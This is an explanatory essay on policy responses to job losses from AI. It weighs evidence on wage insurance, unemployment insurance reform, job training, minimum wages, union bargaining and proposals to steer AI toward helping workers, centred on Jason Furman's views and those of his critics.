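The offer raised the share who found full-time work within those 26 weeks by 4.4 percentage points. According to the Economic Policy Institute, the difference had disappeared by the end of the first year, and over 15 months the people who received the offer earned 4.6% less on average than the others. Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues (2001), in *Testing a Financial Incentive to Promote Re-employment among Displaced Workers*, concluded that the offer had little effect on job searches or employment prospects.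 Only two in ten collected a payment, though those who did received $8,705 on average. The offer hardly changed how long people spent on unemployment benefits, so each one made cost the government a net $1,340.

The lower earnings support the institute's main objection, that wage insurance may push people into worse jobs. The institute also worried that governments would use wage insurance to save money on ordinary benefits. To qualify for an earlier American program, workers had to take a lower-paid job within 26 weeks, although some could have drawn other benefits for two years or more.

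Eight years later, Hyman, Kovak and Leive provided better evidence in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), which Furman cites in his 2024 essay. They examined a federal program for people who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. The program paid half of the lost wage for up to two years, with the same $10,000 cap and a $50,000 earnings limit. Workers had to be at least 50 when they started the new job, so the economists could compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after that age, using payroll records for 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms.

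Other rules also change at 50, including those for disability insurance. To remove their effect, the economists looked at the same age groups in firms whose applications to the trade program had failed. Workers at those firms faced the other changes at 50 but could not get wage insurance.

Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, and the effect faded to zero after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. The gain excludes the insurance payments and came mostly from going back to work about three months sooner. The government saved money because higher tax receipts and lower spending on unemployment benefits outweighed the payments.

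Wage insurance pays people who accept lower wages, but it can still raise their earnings by getting them back to work sooner. Suppose someone who used to earn $50,000 is offered $40,000. With wage insurance the job brings in $45,000, so the worker is more likely to accept it and has more reason to search for offers. Accepting lower offers should reduce pay, as the institute feared, but employers also tend to make worse offers to people who have been out of work for a long time, and returning sooner avoids some of that loss. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that the new jobs were worse or paid less. They also found no sign that wage insurance helped people move into growing industries, which some of its supporters had hoped for.

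The deadline could explain much of the difference between the two countries. Six in ten Canadians who received the offer did not find a job in time to use it. The American program also had a 26-week deadline in its pilot phase, when few people joined. It dropped the deadline in 2009, before most of the study period. The Economic Policy Institute had itself suggested in 2016 that wage insurance would help more without a deadline, and the American results support this.

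The American study is a strong argument for insuring workers around 50, but it provides less evidence about other workers. The Obama plan had no age limit, and a 30-year-old who takes the first available job might give up training that would have paid off for decades. Furman himself described wage insurance in 2020 as protection for older workers, who are less able to retrain. The trade program was also tiny. Just over 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary by the same economists, warns that employers might offer lower wages under a larger program, knowing the government would make up part of the difference. The estimated savings might then shrink or disappear.

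### Insurance against AI

Even an improved unemployment insurance system may not be enough to handle job losses from AI. Equitable Growth argues that unemployment insurance is meant to support people between jobs and steady the economy in a recession, and cannot by itself manage a lasting change in the kinds of work available. If AI removes similar jobs in several industries at once, the people who lose them will compete for the same openings and take longer to find work. Gig workers and many entry-level workers do not qualify for benefits. Among unemployed people who were potentially eligible, almost 75% had not applied, according to a federal finding from 2022 that the group cites.

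The Argument replies that unemployment insurance already exists in all 50 states and can expand to meet many kinds of shock, whereas a new program would need its own rules and administration. The pandemic gives some support to both sides. *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), from the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, says that new claims rose from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, and that by then it was too late for sweeping reform. The system paid tens of millions of people, but Congress had to create a separate program for the self-employed and others it excluded. About 10 million people were on the separate program by the end of May 2020.

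Furman told Congress in 2020 that unemployment insurance could not deal with a long jobs recession by itself, and he doubted that anyone could fix all its faults without making it a fully federal program. He also briefly mentioned a possible jobseeker's allowance, a payment for people who are looking for work but do not qualify for ordinary benefits. Of all the ideas in his testimony, this one would do the most for graduates who cannot find a first job.

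Several proposals from 2026 resemble Furman's 2016 agenda. *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), written for the center-left think tank Third Way, calls for wider eligibility and automatic extra weeks of benefits when layoffs surge. It goes further than Furman did because it would guarantee a minimum benefit nationwide. His agenda would have required 26 weeks of payments but let states set the amount, and according to Equitable Growth, some states replace less than 15% of average weekly wages.

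Third Way's wage insurance proposal is narrower than Obama's. It would cover workers above an unspecified age who take a lower-paid job because of AI. Third Way does not give a payment rate or a total cost, but it suggests ways to raise money. Taxing investment income more like wages would bring in roughly $40 billion a year, and ending a tax break on inherited assets could raise over $200 billion in a decade.

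If the insurance covered only jobs lost to AI, someone would have to decide whether AI, a weak economy or bad management had caused each job loss, a problem the 2016 plan avoided. The trade program's investigators had a similar difficulty separating the effects of imports from those of automation, and they approved only about 60% of applications over its history. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* takes the simpler approach of protecting people who lose a job for any reason, as Furman's proposals did.

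In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan, an economist who has been proposing forms of wage insurance since the 1980s, offers a costed scheme for workers displaced by AI. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework includes wage insurance among its responses to a milder rise in unemployment, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*. Only in its most severe scenario does Anthropic discuss what to do if work no longer provides people with an income.

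Congress has not enacted the permanent reforms Furman proposed in 2016. The pandemic benefits were temporary, and the trade program, which included the country's only federal wage insurance, ended in 2022. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, helped lead a failed attempt to expand unemployment insurance after the pandemic. In May 2026 he was working on a bill to give extra income support to people retraining after losing their jobs to AI, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence*.

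## Education, job-search help and bargaining power

Extra income for people who are retraining helps only if the training leads to a job. Furman wants the government to spend more on education, training and job-search help. He signed the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which contained a long list of specific proposals and was published that December, a month before President Obama left office.

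Furman signed this document jointly with the heads of the White House science, domestic policy and economic policy offices and the country's chief technology officer, and staff from five offices worked on it. The only passage under his name alone is an excerpt from his July 2016 speech against basic income. The list therefore shows what he was prepared to support in government, though he might have ranked the items differently.

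### The 2016 plan

The five officials proposed three strategies. They wanted the government to fund AI research and keep the AI industry competitive, to educate and train people for future jobs, and to support displaced workers while helping workers in general get higher pay. They thought most of these steps would be worth taking even without AI.

The officials' education proposals began with preschool. The United States ranked 28th of 38 OECD countries for the share of four-year-olds in early education, and children from low-income families started kindergarten over a year behind their peers in language skills. The officials also backed Obama's plan for two years of free community college, which could have helped 9 million more students if every state had joined, and they wanted all schools to offer computer science.

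They proposed spending six times as much on job training for adults. The largest federal program trained only about 175,000 people a year. Raising its budget from $3 billion to $18 billion would pay for another 2.5 million people at $6,000 each. The administration was also trying to double the number of registered apprenticeships within five years, and cited research that apprentices earn up to $300,000 more than their peers over a lifetime, though the people employers choose as apprentices might have earned more anyway.

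The officials called for a higher minimum wage, stronger protection for workers who organize unions, and overtime pay for 4.2 million more people under a rule that a court had already put on hold. They also wanted to make it easier to change jobs. Nearly a quarter of American workers need a government license to do their work, and the requirements differ from state to state.

### Testing policies on the present

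In his 2024 essay, Furman argued that governments should choose among policies like these based on what they can test now or have tested recently, rather than design programs around guesses about which jobs will exist. He reasoned that forecasts of technology are often wrong, and that even with a perfect forecast, nobody would know which policies to adopt, because researchers cannot run a randomized trial in an economy that does not exist yet.

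Computer science is an example of how hard it is to predict which skills workers will need. In 2016 Furman and his colleagues expected computing courses to be especially useful in an economy with more AI. By 2024 he thought automation replaces technical skills such as coding more easily than social skills such as managing people. He wanted schools to concentrate on social skills, though he admitted it was unclear how.

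The rest of his education program consists of universal preschool, more college, and more federal money for community college programs with a record of success. He bases it on evidence that people with more education have had higher and steadier employment for as long as data have been available. Furman accepts that part of the gap arises because people who are likely to do well at work are also likely to stay in school, but he thinks there is good evidence that education itself also has a large effect.

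His rule still requires some forecasting. A child who starts preschool at four in 2026 will finish college around 2044, so anyone who pays for that education because of past employment rates is assuming that the pattern will last. Furman replies that he would rather trust a long-standing trend, given how little other evidence there is.

The rule is more useful for short programs, which a government can evaluate within a few years and then change. Furman wants constant evaluation, preferably as a condition of funding. Faster data would help with this. In June, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *'It's not going away'* that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Nela Richardson of the payroll company ADP were working on a live dashboard of AI's effect on entry-level jobs.

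Furman doesn't treat uncertainty as a reason to wait, either. The move from farms to factories caused severe hardship even though governments built universal high schools to help people through it, and he thinks the hardship would have been worse without them. In *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026), Equitable Growth also argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to act.

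### One dollar in a thousand

Active labor market policies prepare people for jobs or help them find one, through training, apprenticeships and job-search help. The United States spends 0.1% of GDP on them, and Denmark spends about twenty times that share. The OECD average was 0.6% in 2014, and American spending had more than halved as a share of GDP over thirty years.

Furman calls American labor markets "very flexible" but "not supportive". The United States has meager unemployment benefits, the lightest labor regulation in the OECD and the second-weakest unions. He suspects that its prime-age employment rate is low partly because it lacks "connective tissue" between workers and jobs. The comparison with Denmark cannot show this by itself, because Denmark also has higher taxes and much stronger unions. Trials of particular programs are better evidence, and Furman describes their results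 as mixed.

Ordinary job-search help is cheap and has a small effect. According to the Executive Office of the President, evaluations typically find that it gets people into work one to two weeks sooner. The help may well be worth its cost, but it would do little about a transition that Furman thinks could last for decades. In Nevada, more intensive counseling raised earnings and shortened unemployment.

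A federal trial in 28 local areas, which the research firm Mathematica reported in 2017, separated the effect of counseling from that of training. Staff randomly assigned jobseekers to receive basic services alone, basic services plus one-to-one help from staff, or both plus access to government-funded training. Over the next 30 months, one-to-one help raised earnings, but access to the training did not. Many people who could not get the funding found training elsewhere, so the trial does not compare training with no training. The result is still discouraging, because the 2016 plan would have expanded the successor to the program it tested sixfold.

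Training for a specific industry has done better. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomized trials of programs that screen low-income applicants, train them for a field such as information technology or health care, and help them find a job in it. Earnings rose by more than 10% after training, and by over 30% in the most successful case, mainly because participants got better-paid work. But the programs accept only applicants who seem likely to finish, so the gains might be smaller if they were expanded to everyone. Some also prepare people for entry-level computing jobs, which AI may now threaten.

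Helping one jobseeker find work can make it harder for another. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues studied job-placement help for educated young people in France who had been out of work for at least six months. They varied the share offered help across 235 areas, from none to all. After eight months, those with the offer were more likely to have a stable job. But the gains soon faded, and they came partly from jobs that jobseekers without the offer would otherwise have got, especially where jobs were scarce. American graduates competing for a shrinking number of first jobs could face the same problem, because coaching them all would not create more vacancies.

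### Does a degree still protect people?

Furman bases his case for more college on graduates' employment record, but AI can now do much of the work that graduates do in their first jobs. He says this is true of his own first job. In 2024 he acknowledged that the benefit of education might weaken over the coming decades.

Some of the weakening began before generative AI. *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, uses Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures to show that graduates aged 22 to 27 usually had lower unemployment than the workforce as a whole in the 1990s and early 2000s, but that this pattern was already shifting before the pandemic.

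The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, a series of blog posts, points out that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees. It concludes that AI is probably not the cause, since young graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. That inference is not completely secure, because graduates who cannot find professional work may take jobs that people without degrees would otherwise have had, which would raise unemployment in both groups. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), says AI may be partly responsible for new graduates' difficulties.

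Having a degree is still better than not having one. The Economic Policy Institute finds that unemployment is rising faster for young graduates than for the overall workforce, but that they still do better than young people who did not go to college. In the summer of 2026, Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment relative to that of young workers without degrees. These comparisons support part of Furman's argument, but they don't show that the next person to enroll would gain enough to justify the cost, particularly in a field where employers have stopped hiring beginners.

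Furman's 2024 preference for social skills fits his later view that running meetings is safer from AI than writing analysis. In his November 2026 post, he also credits his first White House job, and the mentors he had there, with making him the person he is today. Extra years in a classroom might not replace that experience. Apprenticeships come closer, because apprentices learn while working for an employer.

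Some of the best evidence on retraining people already in work comes from *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), by Benjamin Hyman, one of the economists behind the wage insurance study, and three colleagues. They examined 1.6 million spells of federally funded job training between 2012 and 2023 and compared trainees with similar people who had received only job-search help. Training raised the earnings of people from highly exposed occupations, but by about 25% less than for people from less exposed ones. Exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who chose more general training.

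This is more encouraging than the federal trial, but the trainees were not chosen at random and may have been more motivated than the people who only looked for work. Most of them also trained before generative AI existed. The study shows that people from exposed occupations can benefit from retraining, but not how they would do if AI were also taking over the jobs they retrained for.

### How employers hold pay down

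In his 2019 chapter, Furman listed a higher minimum wage and stronger collective bargaining among the possible responses to AI. The reason the 2016 plan gives for both is that employers have gained power over pay because they compete less for workers, a situation economists call monopsony.

Suppose a warehouse pays ten workers $15 an hour and would have to offer $16 to attract an eleventh. It would then have to raise the other ten to $16 too, so the eleventh would add $26 an hour to the wage bill, $16 in wages and $10 in raises. If each worker adds $22 an hour to revenue, the warehouse stops hiring at ten, even though an eleventh would bring in more than the $16 wage. With a minimum wage of $16, the ten earn $16 anyway, and the eleventh adds only $16 to the wage bill. The warehouse hires the eleventh, and both pay and employment rise. A union could achieve the same result by negotiating a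 $16 rate for everyone.

But if the minimum wage were above $22, the warehouse would cut jobs, and AI could lower that threshold. If a machine could do the same work for $14 an hour, the warehouse would have a reason to replace people at a $16 minimum. A higher minimum wage is therefore safer in jobs that are hard to automate. The 2016 plan also warned that AI might increase employers' bargaining power, because displaced workers would compete for the remaining jobs and large AI firms might face fewer rivals.

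Furman has given bargaining power less and less space in his published programs. It had its own heading in the 2016 joint plan, but only part of a sentence in his 2019 chapter. In his 2024 essay, he cites the low minimum wage and weak unions as evidence that American labor markets are flexible, and does not propose changing either.

By contrast, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) calls excess employer power the root cause of inequality and unemployment that people wrongly blame on AI. In a May webinar, its economists argued that technology mostly determines how fast the economy grows, while policies and institutions determine who gains. They would keep unemployment low, improve social insurance and make it easier to form unions.

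Both positions treat AI as a reason to fix old problems, and Furman's chapter also recommends boosting demand across the economy. The two differ over what goes wrong when a worker loses a job to a machine. Furman worries that the worker lacks the skills or contacts to find another good job, which a union contract elsewhere would not solve. The institute worries that the next employer will pay too little, which training may not solve. But unions bargain mainly by threatening to stop work, and that threat is weaker if AI can do the job. The institute's economists said that if AI did cause unprecedented job losses, ownership of AI would have to be redistributed.

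### Can governments steer AI?

A "token tax", a charge on AI use that would slow its adoption, came up in the same webinar. Furman doubts that governments could successfully limit job-replacing AI or redirect inventors toward AI that helps workers. Economists struggle to predict whether an invention will replace workers or make them more productive, and sometimes disagree even afterwards. Many people and companies develop new technology, and a government could not dissuade all of them from pursuing a profitable idea. He thinks labor policy should mostly "take technology as given".

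Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, make the opposite case. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable. In aircraft maintenance, for example, an AI tool that let "any kid with a screwdriver" service a plane would make a trained mechanic's expertise worth less. A tool that suggested tests and procedures, but left the mechanic to judge what to do, could make that expertise worth more. They also describe a Chinese delivery platform that gave workers with hearing impairments a chatbot to handle phone calls with customers. These workers had been getting worse reviews than others, but the gap closed once they had the chatbot.

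The three economists' best argument is that companies may automate even when it makes the economy less productive. For example, a product might earn $100, of which skilled workers receive $60 and the owners $40. If automation cuts the total to $90 but lets the owners keep $60, they still gain $20. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms target tasks in which workers earn more than they could elsewhere. The broader claim that most investment in AI favors automation has less support, and Acemoglu and colleagues call the evidence for it anecdotal.

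They also think the government has more influence than Furman suggests. It pays for 43% of American health care and 92% of spending on schools, so it can choose AI that supports nurses and teachers. After a 2009 law offered hospitals incentives to adopt electronic health records, the share using them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. This shows that public money can spread a technology quickly, but choosing one that raises the value of workers' skills is harder.

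The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can identify such a technology in advance. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, he complains that the proposal never makes clear what the term means. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, builds on that criticism and argues that millions of business decisions shape technology's effect on jobs. In the maintenance example, an assistant that makes each mechanic twice as productive might raise mechanics' pay or let the airline employ half as many.

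Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to work better as a collaborator than as a replacement because it is too unreliable to act alone. Their argument weakens as AI improves.

Furman is not completely opposed to steering. The 2016 plan he signed states that public policy can help shape the direction of technological change, and in 2024 he suggested that governments look into AI tutors and AI job-search help. His objection is also weaker against one of the three economists' proposals, a change to the tax code. They say that the code now taxes a company much more heavily for hiring people than for buying software to replace them. Officials could equalize the two without predicting which inventions help workers. But this would probably slow automation somewhat, and Furman complained in 2017 that rich countries had too little of it.
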